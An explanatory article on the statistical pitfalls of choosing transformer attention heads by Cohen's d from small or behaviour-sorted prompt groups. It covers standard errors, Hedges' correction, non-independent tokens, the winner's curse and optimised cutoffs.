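# Choosing attention heads by Cohen's d: what goes wrong when the effect sizes come from small groups and are computed after seeing the data

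## Attention heads, Cohen's d and the decisions based on it

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A mid-sized model has about a thousand heads. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, often want to know which few heads matter for some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. They can run the model on two groups of prompts, compute a number for every head on every prompt, and compare the groups head by head. They often make this comparison with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the values around them. They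 then study further, switch off or monitor the heads with the largest values of d.

Choosing attention heads by Cohen's d takes little compute, but it has a known weakness when each group holds only a few prompts. Every d then has a large random error, and a researcher who keeps the heads with the largest values tends to keep those whose d was overestimated by chance. How much harm this does depends mostly on how the researcher uses the values afterwards.

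### What a head score measures

At each token position, a head compares that position with the ones before it and turns the comparison into weights that add up to one, called the head's attention. The head then mixes information from the positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector that each position carries from layer to layer. In their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) write the attention output of a layer as a sum over its heads. Researchers can therefore remove one head's term in an experiment and leave the rest of the layer alone.

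The induction head is a well-known example. When token B follows token A in a text and A appears again later, an induction head attends from the second A back to B, which helps the model predict B next. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for browsing heads. They find induction heads with an "induction score", the average attention a head gives to the right earlier token in such repeats.

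A head score is any such number computed for one head on one prompt. The simplest is the head's attention to a chosen span of text. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, asked models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that fell on X. They averaged this share over all heads and layers, but without the averaging it gives one score per head. The score shows where a head reads from, which may or may not affect the answer.

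Ablation directly measures a head's effect on the model's answer. The researcher replaces the head's output with something else, usually zero, an average or the value from another run, and records how the model's output changes. (Zheng and colleagues call it activation patching when the value comes from another run.) In the experiment of *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), the model reads a persuasive prompt with one head's output replaced by that head's output from a clean run, and the score is the resulting change in the probability of the correct option. Most heads scored close to zero. In Llama 3, head 24 in layer 17 had the largest effect. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the effect of more than a thousand heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct on words that the prompt forbids. Nearly all had almost no influence, but a few outliers moved the output by up to 4 logits,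 the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

The third kind of score measures how far a head's output vector points along a direction that represents some concept. This direction often comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to distinguish, for instance, harmful requests from harmless ones. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits a score of this kind that other researchers had used to find heads responsible for social bias. The calculation projects each head's output onto a reference direction, sets negative values to zero, squares the rest and averages over the tokens of the response.

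One head can have all three. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a head in a 160-million-parameter model that puts 0.934 of its attention on the second mention of a repeated name. Its output has a projection of −6.220 on the direction for that name, which makes the model less likely to predict it. The head was selected by a different score, the effect of replacing its output with an average. The paper therefore calls the size of that effect "selection-conditioned" and warns against treating the other two numbers as independent confirmation of the selection.

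The scores also take different amounts of compute, which partly explains why groups of prompts are often small. A single run of the model gives the attention and the projection of every head. Ablation needs a separate run for each head on each prompt, so testing 1,024 heads on twenty prompts takes 20,480 runs.

### Cohen's d

For two groups of prompts, Cohen's d is

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

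where the two x̄ are the mean head scores, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations within the groups, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of prompts. The quantity s is the pooled standard deviation, in which the larger group counts for more. The formula appears in this form in Poldrack (2020), in *Statistical Thinking for the 21st Century*.

Suppose a model refuses some harmful requests and complies with others. One head puts on average 0.42 of its attention on the harmful phrase in the requests the model refused and 0.30 in those it complied with. The standard deviation is 0.15 in both groups, so the pooled standard deviation is also 0.15 and d = (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.15 = 0.8. If the attention shares in both groups are normally distributed, about 21 percent of the requests the model complied with are still above the average for refused requests.

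Cohen's d doesn't show how large the raw difference is. Means of 0.020 and 0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.010 also give 0.8, although the head's attention has shifted by less than one percentage point. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the same caution about its own results, which use Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples. A large g means that two classes of prompts differ reliably, but the deviation itself may be small. A very small standard deviation can also inflate d. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 without examples in the prompt to 0.866 with them, a large improvement, and d was 10.98. Without examples, the model had failed in almost exactly the same way every time, so the spread in that condition was close to zero, which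 made d enormous. The paper advises against treating the figure as a precise quantity.

The distinction between the observed d and the true d matters more than either of these. The observed d, 0.8 in the worked case, describes the prompts the researcher happened to use. The true d is the value that unlimited prompts from the same two populations would give. With small groups, the observed d can be far from the true d.

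Jacob Cohen, the psychologist after whom the measure is named, labelled a value of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992), he wrote that a medium effect should be "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", and that he set small noticeably below medium but not so low as to be trivial, and large the same distance above. He made these definitions "subjectively", and advised using them only when a researcher has no better basis for an estimate, since what counts as large varies with the field and the method. Later users have turned his three points into bands, which sometimes differ. For example, "very large" begins at 1.4 in Poldrack's textbook and at 1.2 in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* Surveys of published work provide some empirical support for the medium label, because they found that the average effect in various fields was near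 0.5. However, those surveys cover the behavioural and social sciences, so they give no reason to call 0.8 a large difference in an attention share.

### Two meanings of "post hoc"

Papers on attention heads can be post hoc in two ways that have little to do with each other.

The first is how the groups arise. A researcher who writes ten harmful and ten harmless prompts sets the groups before the model runs, but one who compares requests the model refused with requests it complied with has to sort them by the model's behaviour. Nguyen and Salim compared attention between correctly and incorrectly answered questions, and Alam compared responses that commit to one of two social groups with responses that decline to choose. Sorting by behaviour is legitimate and often the only way to study the behaviour, but the researcher loses control over the size of the groups. Alam put 60 questions to two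 models with an instruction to reason step by step. Nine responses from one model and six from the other committed to a social group and could be classified by the labelling rule, and six were too few to compute the comparison. The groups may also differ in more than the behaviour of interest. In a follow-up experiment with four prompt conditions, the condition alone explained 64 percent of the variance in Alam's head score, far more than the label the score was supposed to reflect.

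In statistics, "post hoc" more often describes the analysis. An analysis is post hoc if the researcher decided on it after seeing results, including which score to use, which layers to include, which prompts to drop and where to put the cutoff. A researcher comparing refused with complied requests can make all these choices beforehand. Even with two hand-written groups, a researcher can try six scores and publish the one with the largest d. The upward bias comes from choosing after seeing the results, however the groups were formed.

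Statisticians call work exploratory when it generates a hypothesis and confirmatory when it tests a hypothesis, fixed in advance, on data that played no part in forming it. Exploration is worthwhile, and Luger and colleagues built their tool for it. In a typical session, they say, a user picks a head that is extreme on some metric and browses its attention patterns. They call one of their statistical views "a hypothesis-generation tool rather than a test". While browsing a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, they noticed that it attended from a place name to items that did not belong to that place, for instance from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. They then generated 185 new sentences, each naming a country and five cities, one of them foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Because they formed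 the hypothesis before generating these sentences, the result is stronger evidence than the examples that suggested it, at least for sentences of this form. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text.

Sometimes a later test contradicts the exploratory result. Alam's exploratory comparison strongly suggested that the supposed bias heads were tracking response length. On one model, a ranking of heads by length and a ranking by bias correlated at −0.95. With the heads already fixed, Alam wrote down four predictions before running an experiment that varied length separately, and two failed. Among the responses to a prompt that asked for one short sentence, length explained 1 percent of the variance in the score, and Alam dropped the length explanation.

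Both kinds of work need enough data. Statisticians judge whether a study has enough by its power, the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Cohen proposed 0.80 as a reasonable target. At the conventional 5 percent significance level, reaching it takes 26 cases in each group for a d of 0.8, 64 for a d of 0.5 and 393 for a d of 0.2. A study with too few cases for the effect size that matters is underpowered, so 30 prompts per group are enough if the true d is 0.8 but far too few if it is 0.5. The cases must also be independent, and ten paraphrases of one request count as closer to one case than to ten.

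### What researchers do with the number

Once a researcher has a d for every head, four decisions commonly follow.

One way to choose heads is to set a cutoff on d and keep every head above it. The cutoff may come from Cohen's labels or from the data, for example when the researcher sees a gap in the d values at 0.9 and sets the cutoff there. If the researcher then keeps the same cutoff for later models or datasets, it is a frozen threshold.

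A cutoff can also apply to the raw head score. With means of 0.42 and 0.30, a researcher might take the midpoint, 0.36, and have a monitor flag any new request on which the head's attention share exceeds it. Such cutoffs can also be used to select heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counted heads as specialised if they favoured their target position at least thirtyfold, which gave 18.8 percent of the heads in the small model Pythia 160M. A separate calibration used a null model, a version of the measurement with a random target in place of the real one, and kept heads above its 99th percentile, which gave 18.1 percent. The two cutoffs select nearly the same share of heads, but only the null-based one has a stated justification.

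The third use of d is in planning a follow-up study, where a researcher uses the d from the pilot to work out how many prompts to collect. An observed d of 0.8 leads to 26 prompts per group. If the true value is 0.5, the study needs 64 per group, so the plan is 38 short in each.

Finally, the researcher can rank the heads and keep the top k, which requires choosing k but no cutoff. *Thought Anchors* (2025) selects the 16 heads that focus most sharply on particular sentences of a model's reasoning. The method that Alam audited takes the heads that score highest on biased responses and removes those that also score highest on unbiased ones; with k set at 20, this left ten heads on each model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) picks five of 144 heads by their ablation effect on one set of prompts, then measures the effect again on another set. None of the three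 ranks by d, but any per-head number could be used instead, and d often looks attractive because it puts heads with very different spreads on one scale.

### A model with 1,024 heads

A researcher might study a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in Alam's audit, has this layout. She has twenty harmful requests on unrelated subjects, ten that the model refused and ten that it complied with. For every head and request, she records the share of attention that falls on the harmful phrase, which gives her 20,480 numbers. She then computes d for each head from the two groups' means and their pooled standard deviation. She now has 1,024 values of d and no other prompts to check them against.

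## How much one effect size from a small group can tell

Suppose the researcher cares about only one of the 1,024 heads. She picked it because of an earlier study of a related model, before running her own twenty requests. Its d comes out at 0.8. This is the most favourable case for a small study, because nobody has searched for a large value, but the true d could still be much smaller or larger than 0.8.

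### The standard error of d

If she repeated the study many times, each time with ten new refused requests and ten new complied ones, d would come out differently each time. The standard deviation of those values is the standard error of d. For two independent groups it is approximately

$$SE(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}}$$

The first term comes from the two averages. In units of the within-group standard deviation, the average of n scores has a variance of 1/n, and the two variances add up to the first term, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. The second term comes from the divisor, the pooled standard deviation, which is itself an estimate. An error in it changes d in proportion to d. With d at 0.8 and ten prompts per group, the terms are 0.200 and 0.016, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the averages. Meta-analysts use the formula routinely, for instance in *Fructose-containing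 sugars and metabolic risk*, a review of nutrition studies.

The researcher's standard error is therefore 0.46. Her 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.8, from about −0.1 to 1.7, which is about twice the value Cohen called large. Intervals built this way contain the true d in about 95 percent of studies.

A published example with the same group size gives a similar result. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, uses invented ratings of two films, with ten people rating each. The average ratings were 8.7 and 7.7, d was 1.13, and the difference was statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for d was 0.16 to 2.06 by a more exact method than the formula, which gives 0.19 to 2.07. Lakens concludes that people probably do prefer the first film, but "we hardly have any idea of how large the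 difference is".

The interval narrows slowly as the groups grow, and it depends heavily on the smaller group:

| Prompts in the two groups | Standard error at d = 0.8 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.66 | −0.5 to 2.1 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.46 | −0.1 to 1.7 |
| 6 and 54 | 0.44 | −0.1 to 1.7 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.27 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.15 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

Sorting prompts by the model's behaviour can easily produce groups as unequal as 6 and 54, as with the six usable responses out of 60 in Alam's audit. Sixty prompts split this way give about as much information as 10.8 in each group, hardly more than twenty prompts split evenly. Adding to the larger group soon stops helping. With six requests the model refused and a million it complied with, the standard error would still be 0.41. A paper that reports only the total number of prompts can therefore make its d look much more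 precise than it is.

### Hedges' correction

Cohen's d also runs slightly too high on average in small samples, even when nobody selects anything. The cause is the division by an estimated standard deviation. When the estimate is too small by some amount, it raises d more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying d by

$$1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}$$

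The correction factor is 0.96 for ten prompts per group and 0.90 for five. It reduces the researcher's 0.8 to 0.77, and would have reduced it to 0.72 with five prompts per group. Lakens recommends reporting g routinely because it takes no extra effort. But a correction of 0.03 makes little difference when the standard error is 0.46.

Hedges' g also doesn't correct for choosing heads because their values are large. It removes the average error across all the values a study might produce, but values selected for being large still tend to be too high (the winner's curse). All 1,024 heads have the same group sizes, so the correction multiplies every d by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a head with a true d of zero reaches 0.8 by chance, the correction lowers it only to 0.77.

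### Power computed from the observed d

A researcher with an unclear result may ask how much power the study had. Some statistical software calculates this as the probability of a significant result if the true d equals the observed d. For an observed d of 0.8 with ten prompts per group, this "observed power" is about 0.40, which seems to show that the test missed significance because the study was too small.

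Observed power only restates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true d were zero. For a given pair of group sizes, d determines the test statistic t, and t determines both the p-value and the observed power. Here t is 0.8 × √5 = 1.79 and p is about 0.09, so anyone who knows the p-value can work out the observed power of 0.40 without seeing the data. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, prove this for a simple one-sided test, where a result exactly at the significance level has an observed power of one half and one that misses significance has less. They warn that the one-half figure does not apply to every test. In a two-sided test the observed power at the threshold is slightly higher, and with a skewed test statistic it can be far higher.

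They also show that a common use of observed power leads to a contradiction. Its advocates take a non-significant result with high observed power as good evidence that there is no effect. For example, two heads tested on ten prompts per group might have observed d values of 0.8 and 0.3. Their observed powers are roughly 0.40 and 0.10, so by this reasoning the first head offers better evidence of no effect. But its p-value is 0.09 and the other's is about 0.5, so the data are stronger evidence against "no effect" for the first head.

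Two posts on Replication Index, a blog about research methods in psychology, accept the argument only in part. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that the observed power of a single test is often uninformative but makes an exception for values near 1. A later post, *The Abuse of Effect Sizes*, rejects the objection that a number is uninformative because it is a transformation of the p-value, since a confidence interval is a transformation of the same information. It finds a better objection in the calculation's use of a noisy estimate in place of the true effect. Among significant results where the true effect is zero, observed power averages about 62 percent, although the real chance of a significant result was 5 percent.

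The post then applies the same objection to effect sizes. A d of 0.60 with an interval from 0.06 to 1.14 supports the claim that the effect is positive, but not that it is moderate or large. The post suggests, as one possible rule, that papers should not report a point estimate until the sampling error is below 0.1, which would take 216 prompts per group at a d of 0.8. That rule seems too strict, and the post concedes that nobody can compute an interval without the point estimate. Much of its argument also concerns published results that were selected for being statistically significant. A head fixed in advance has not been selected that way, but the post's warning about imprecision still applies to her in full.

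A power calculation is useful when the effect size comes from somewhere other than the data. If the researcher had decided beforehand that a true d of 0.5 would matter, she could have calculated that ten prompts per group would give her about an 18 percent chance of detecting it. Hoenig and Heisey recommend using the confidence interval once the results are in, since it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

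A wide interval also makes it hard to show that a head does not matter. In an equivalence test, a researcher first chooses the largest effect she would consider negligible, say 0.5 in either direction, and then checks whether the 90 percent interval lies wholly inside that range. With ten prompts per group, the interval runs from −0.74 to 0.74 even when the observed d is exactly zero, so no result from a study of this size could show that a head is irrelevant by this standard.

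### What counts as one prompt

The n in all these formulas is the number of independent cases. If each group has ten requests of 50 tokens, it has 500 attention values, and a researcher who enters 500 for each n gets an interval of 0.7 to 0.9 around a d of 0.8. That interval is far too narrow, because tokens from the same request share its topic, wording and length, and their scores tend to be high or low together.

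Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of values per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two values from the same prompt. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Dividing 500 by 15.7 gives about 32, so the 500 tokens carry as much information about the group's average as 32 tokens would if each came from a different request. The interval around 0.8 then runs from about 0.3 to 1.3. Longer requests barely help. However many tokens each of the ten requests has, the effective number cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33.

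The simplest remedy is to average over the tokens of each request first and compute d from the ten averages in each group. This changes d as well as its error. Averaging cancels much of the token-to-token variation, and with ρ = 0.3 the standard deviation of the request averages is only 0.56 times that of single tokens. The difference between the groups stays the same, so a d of 0.8 per token becomes 1.4 per request. The head is the same and the evidence has hardly changed, since t is about 3.2 both ways once the per-token calculation allows for the correlation between tokens in the same request.

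Brandmaier (2026) explains in *Rethinking Cohen's d* that the standard deviation in the divisor includes measurement error as well as real differences between cases, so a more reliable measurement gives a larger d for the same effect. He proposes reading the letter d as "detectability". For attention heads, a cutoff of 0.8 is therefore much easier to meet with scores averaged over a whole request than with scores at a single token. Two papers that average differently can apply the same cutoff to the same head and reach opposite decisions.

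Paraphrases cause a similar loss. If scores on paraphrases of one request correlate at 0.8, ten paraphrases count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2 requests. The researcher can't detect this loss from the paraphrases alone, because when a whole group comes from a single template, its standard deviation reflects only changes of wording, not differences between requests. The resulting d may be very large and correct for that template, but it is weak evidence about refusals in general.

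Repeated runs add no information if they are deterministic. A transformer that processes the same prompt twice produces the same attention weights, apart from tiny numerical differences. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* ran its models with random sampling turned off and notes that repeated calls with identical prompts then return identical outputs. Here ρ is 1, so running every prompt five times gives a design effect of 5, and fifty scores per group carry only as much information as ten. A researcher who counted fifty would get an interval of about 0.4 to 1.2, which wrongly excludes zero. With sampling turned on, repeated responses to a prompt add some information, but they still aren't independent because they share that prompt.

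Behavioural scientists often face the same structure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a repeated game in pairs and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players reacted to what their opponents had just done, so two people in the same pair were not independent. The paper's standard errors are based on 172 pairs. In a study of heads, the equivalent of the pair is usually the request or the template.

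### Scores that d describes badly

The standard error formula also assumes that scores in both groups are roughly normally distributed with similar spreads. Head scores often don't meet these assumptions, because attention shares lie between 0 and 1, and many heads give a particular phrase almost no attention on most prompts and a great deal on a few.

Suppose a head gives the harmful phrase a share of exactly 0.02 in all ten complied requests and in nine of the ten refused ones, and a higher share in the tenth. Then d is 0.45 whether that higher share is 0.05 or 0.95, because raising it increases the difference between the averages and the standard deviation by the same factor. If three refused requests have the same higher share, d is 0.88. Cohen's label for this is "large", although the phrase's share in the other seven refused requests is the same as in the complied ones.

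A plot of the twenty scores would show this, and the probability of superiority would too. The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly drawn refused request scores higher than a randomly drawn complied one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.55 with one odd request and 0.65 with three, whereas normally distributed scores with a d of 0.88 would give 0.73. The researcher can compute it by comparing every refused request with every complied one, and it does not depend on how extreme the odd values are. With ten prompts per group, the estimate still has a wide margin of error.

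Scores that hardly vary distort d in the opposite direction. This happens easily near a bound, where scores have little room to vary. For example, average shares of 0.0010 and 0.0016 with a standard deviation of 0.0002 give a d of 3. *Effect Sizes*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, gives an example from psychology. Children compare two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart, and this raw difference in reaction time shrinks as they get older. The variation in their reaction times shrinks even more, so the standardised effect grows from grade to grade.

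*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* also attributes its d of 10.98 to a near-zero spread, but other figures in the paper contradict this. With so small a spread, the score without examples would have a very narrow confidence interval, but its interval, 0.461 to 0.589, is the widest of those listed. The paper also reports a d of 1.70 for Gemini Flash Lite, with 200 news articles in each condition. An ordinary two-group d of that size would give a t of 17 and a p-value of practically zero, but the paper's permutation test gave a p-value of 0.23.

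The likelier cause is the wrong divisor. The improvement was 0.341 and d was 10.98, which implies a divisor of 0.031. That is close to the standard error of the overall score, which is about 0.033 based on the confidence interval. The standard deviation of single answers must be much larger, because answers scored 0 or 1 that are right about half the time have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Dividing by a pooled standard deviation of single answers would give a d of roughly 0.8. A standard error shrinks as more prompts are added, so a "d" computed with it can grow without limit while the effect stays the same. A reader who sees a d above 5 should check the divisor and the raw scores before looking for an explanation in the model.

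When a manipulation changes the spread as well as the average, Lakens suggests using Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation of the control group alone. In the refusal study, the control group would probably be the complied requests. But in the example with one odd request, the complied group has no spread and Δ is infinite, so this divisor needs the same check.

### Matched prompts

Some studies build their prompts in pairs, for instance a harmful request and a harmless twin that differs in one phrase. The researcher can then subtract the two scores within each pair and divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This is the paired version of Cohen's d, usually written d_z. If both groups have the same standard deviation and the two scores in a pair correlate at r, then

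$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The two versions are equal at r = 0.5, and the paired one is larger when r is higher. Lakens reanalyses the invented film ratings as if ten people had each seen both films. The ratings correlate at 0.726, and the same twenty numbers give a d_z of 1.50 instead of a d of 1.13. The p-value falls from 0.022 to 0.001.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation that both members of a pair share, such as topic and length. Whether d_z also measures the size of the effect is disputed. Lakens cites critics who consider it an overestimate, because the correlation within pairs makes an effect easier to detect without making it larger. He recommends using d_z to plan a study, but reporting a version based on the ordinary standard deviations so that readers can compare studies with different designs.

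The distinction matters for attention heads because a head's scores on twin prompts that differ in one phrase may correlate very highly. At r = 0.9, an unpaired d of 0.8 becomes a d_z of 1.8, and a d_z cutoff of 0.8 would admit heads whose unpaired d is only 0.36. Papers that report a d for matched prompts should therefore name the version and give r. A reader can then calculate the unpaired d by multiplying the paired t by √(2(1−r)/n), as *Mental fatigue is linked with attentional bias for sad stimuli* does for its own paired data. For the film ratings this gives 1.11, close to the original 1.13.

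Ten pairs also give only ten independent cases, even though they contain twenty requests. A paired design rarely suits a comparison of refused requests with fulfilled ones, because a pair is usable only if the model refuses one request and complies with the other.

### When the effect is very large

Researchers who use few prompts sometimes argue that effects inside a network are so large that a handful of cases is enough. This is often true for the direction of the effect. With ten prompts per group, the observed d has the wrong sign in about 33 percent of studies if the true d is 0.2, 13 percent if it is 0.5 and 4 percent if it is 0.8. If the true d is 3, this happens in fewer than one in a billion studies, at least with normal scores and independent prompts. With a d of 3, a randomly drawn request that the model refused scores higher than a randomly drawn one it complied with 98 percent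 of the time.

The size of the effect is still uncertain when the true d is 3. The second term of the standard error, which was negligible at 0.8, is now the larger of the two, and the standard error rises to 0.65. Most studies would then find a d between about 1.7 and 4.3. This range is slightly too narrow, because the approximation is less accurate for large effects, and an exact calculation gives a standard error of about 0.73. Ten prompts per group are enough to show that such a head responds differently to the two kinds of request, but not to estimate d precisely enough to reuse it, for instance as the expected effect in another model.

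The defence also assumes that the researcher knows the effect is large. If the evidence is an observed d of 1.5 from the same twenty requests, the interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5, so a medium effect is still possible. An earlier measurement on other prompts would be better evidence, as would a mechanism that makes near-perfect separation plausible, as with an induction head on repeated text.

A very large d can also mean that something other than the supposed cause produced the effect. *Effect Sizes* discusses a study of parole hearings in which favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent to almost none before each of the judges' breaks and then recovered. The drop has a Cohen's d of about 2, as large as the difference in height between Dutch men and women. That is far too large for mental fatigue, according to the chapter, and other researchers found that the order of the cases was not random,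 because those likely to succeed tended to come first. Sorting requests by the model's behaviour can lead to the same mistake. If the refused requests happen to be shorter, the harmful phrase makes up more of each one and may draw a larger share of attention for that reason alone. A head that has nothing to do with refusal could then have a d of 3, and adding a thousand more requests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

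## What happens when an observed effect size becomes a threshold

When the researcher picked a single head in advance, its observed d of 0.8 was about as likely to be too low as too high. If she instead keeps only the heads whose d passes a cutoff, the values she keeps are too high on average, because a head is more likely to pass when chance error raises its d.

### Deriving the winner's curse

The most familiar cutoff is statistical significance. Suppose a head has a true d of 0.5, and the researcher will report it only if the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. With ten prompts per group, t must be at least 2.10. Since t = d × √5, the observed d must be at least 2.10/√5 = 0.94.

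The observed d varies around the true effect of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.45, so the study's power is only about 0.18. Because a positive estimate must reach about 0.94 to be significant, every significant positive estimate is at least 0.94/0.5 = 1.9 times the true effect, however carefully she ran the experiment.

The average significant estimate is larger still. Write δ for the true d, d̂ for the observed one and c for the cutoff. If d̂ is roughly normally distributed, the average of the values above the cutoff is

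$$E[\hat d \mid \hat d > c] = \delta + SE \cdot \frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\delta}{SE}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. Here a is (0.94 − 0.5)/0.45 = 0.98. The curve's height at that point is 0.247 and the area to its right is 0.164, so the fraction is 1.51. Multiplying by 0.45 gives a bias of 0.68 and an average of about 1.2, more than twice the true value.

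With larger groups, both the cutoff and the bias fall. For a true d of 0.5:

| Prompts per group | Smallest significant d | Power | Average significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The same bias arises wherever people use one dataset both to choose and to measure. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in product experiments at Meta, where the company launches the changes that tested well. They note that the bias increases with the noise and the height of the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

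### Errors of magnitude and sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, turned this into a routine check on a study. The researcher supplies the standard error and a plausible true effect from outside her own data. The calculation returns the power and two further numbers. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign.

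Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study that found a difference of 17 percentage points in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. These two figures imply a standard error of 8.1 points. Support for Barack Obama had moved by only 7 points during the 2012 campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were 2 points, the study would have a power of 0.06. A significant result would have the wrong sign 24 percent of the time and would on average be 9.7 times too large.

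According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 percent, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10 percent. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) adapts their calculation to Cohen's d. With a true d of 0.2 and 33 people per group, power is 13 percent. Significant estimates are on average 3.1 times the true size, but only 2 percent have the wrong sign. With the same true d and ten prompts per group, about 12 percent of significant estimates have the wrong sign. A researcher who got the wrong sign for a head would report that it attends more to the harmful phrase when the model complies, although it actually attends more when the model refuses.

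Statisticians disagree about how useful these numbers are for judging a single study. *Beyond Power Calculations* recommends calculating them both before and after data collection, but Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use them himself because he doesn't want to summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised when Gelman told him that their value was mainly rhetorical. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they are useful for teaching but that researchers have better options for reporting, such as the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could have been significant.

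The critical effect size seems better to report beside a result than the exaggeration ratio, because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. Someone who doubts a finding can always get a larger exaggeration ratio by assuming a smaller true effect, but the critical d for ten prompts per group is 0.94 regardless of the assumed effect. The exaggeration ratio is more useful in planning, when the researcher has to assume a plausible effect anyway.

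### Keeping every head above 0.8

The researcher might skip the significance test and keep every head whose observed d is at least 0.8 in either direction, because Cohen called 0.8 large. With ten prompts per group, a head with a true d of zero meets that threshold about 9 percent of the time. If none of the 1,024 heads has any true effect, about 93 of them pass.

Now suppose that 20 heads have a true d of 0.8 and the other 1,004 have a true d of zero. About half of the 20 will have an observed d above 0.8 and pass. About 91 of the others will pass too, so she selects about 101 heads, of which about one in ten has a real effect. The d values hardly help her tell them apart, because the real heads that pass average about 1.2 and the false ones about 1.0 in absolute value. She also misses about ten real heads, which look like any other head below the cutoff.

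More heads wrongly pass the cutoff if every head has a small true effect, which is arguably more realistic for a trained network than true effects of exactly zero. If all 1,024 heads have a true d of 0.2, about 123 pass a cutoff meant for large effects.

These counts are averages over many possible sets of prompts. All heads process the same twenty requests, so their scores are correlated. This doesn't change the averages, but it makes the count in any one study less predictable. If the heads were independent, the count that averages 93 would usually fall between about 75 and 111. With correlated heads, one odd request can push a whole cluster over the cutoff, so a count far above 93 is weak evidence that some heads have a real effect.

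The number of heads selected by chance depends heavily on group size. With no true effects, the same cutoff of 0.8 selects about 247 heads at five prompts per group, 93 at ten, 3 at thirty and practically none at a hundred. The error rate of a fixed threshold therefore changes greatly when a later study uses a different number of prompts. If a small study selects 93 heads and a larger one selects 3, the additional prompts alone may explain the drop, even if both papers state the same criterion.

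A head whose true d equals the cutoff passes only half the time, whether each group has thirty prompts or three hundred. To catch most heads with a true d of 0.8, the researcher has to set the cutoff well below 0.8. A cutoff that low lets in too many false positives unless the groups are large.

### The cutoff that separates the groups best

Choosing a cutoff on the raw head score by trying different values raises a further difficulty. For a monitor, the researcher might pick the attention share that correctly sorts the most of her twenty requests into refused and complied, then report how well it sorted those same requests.

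Medical researchers have long chosen cutoffs for biomarkers, such as the share of a tumour's cells that are copying their DNA, by trying many and keeping the one that gives the smallest p-value for the difference between high-risk and low-risk patients. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned against this practice in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Trying many cutoffs makes it more likely that one will separate the patients well by chance, which raises the rate of false positives and exaggerates the difference between the two groups. The best cutoff also tends to change from one study to the next. Polley (2021) suggests that the lack of reproducible cutoffs may be one reason so few published biomarkers have reached clinical use.

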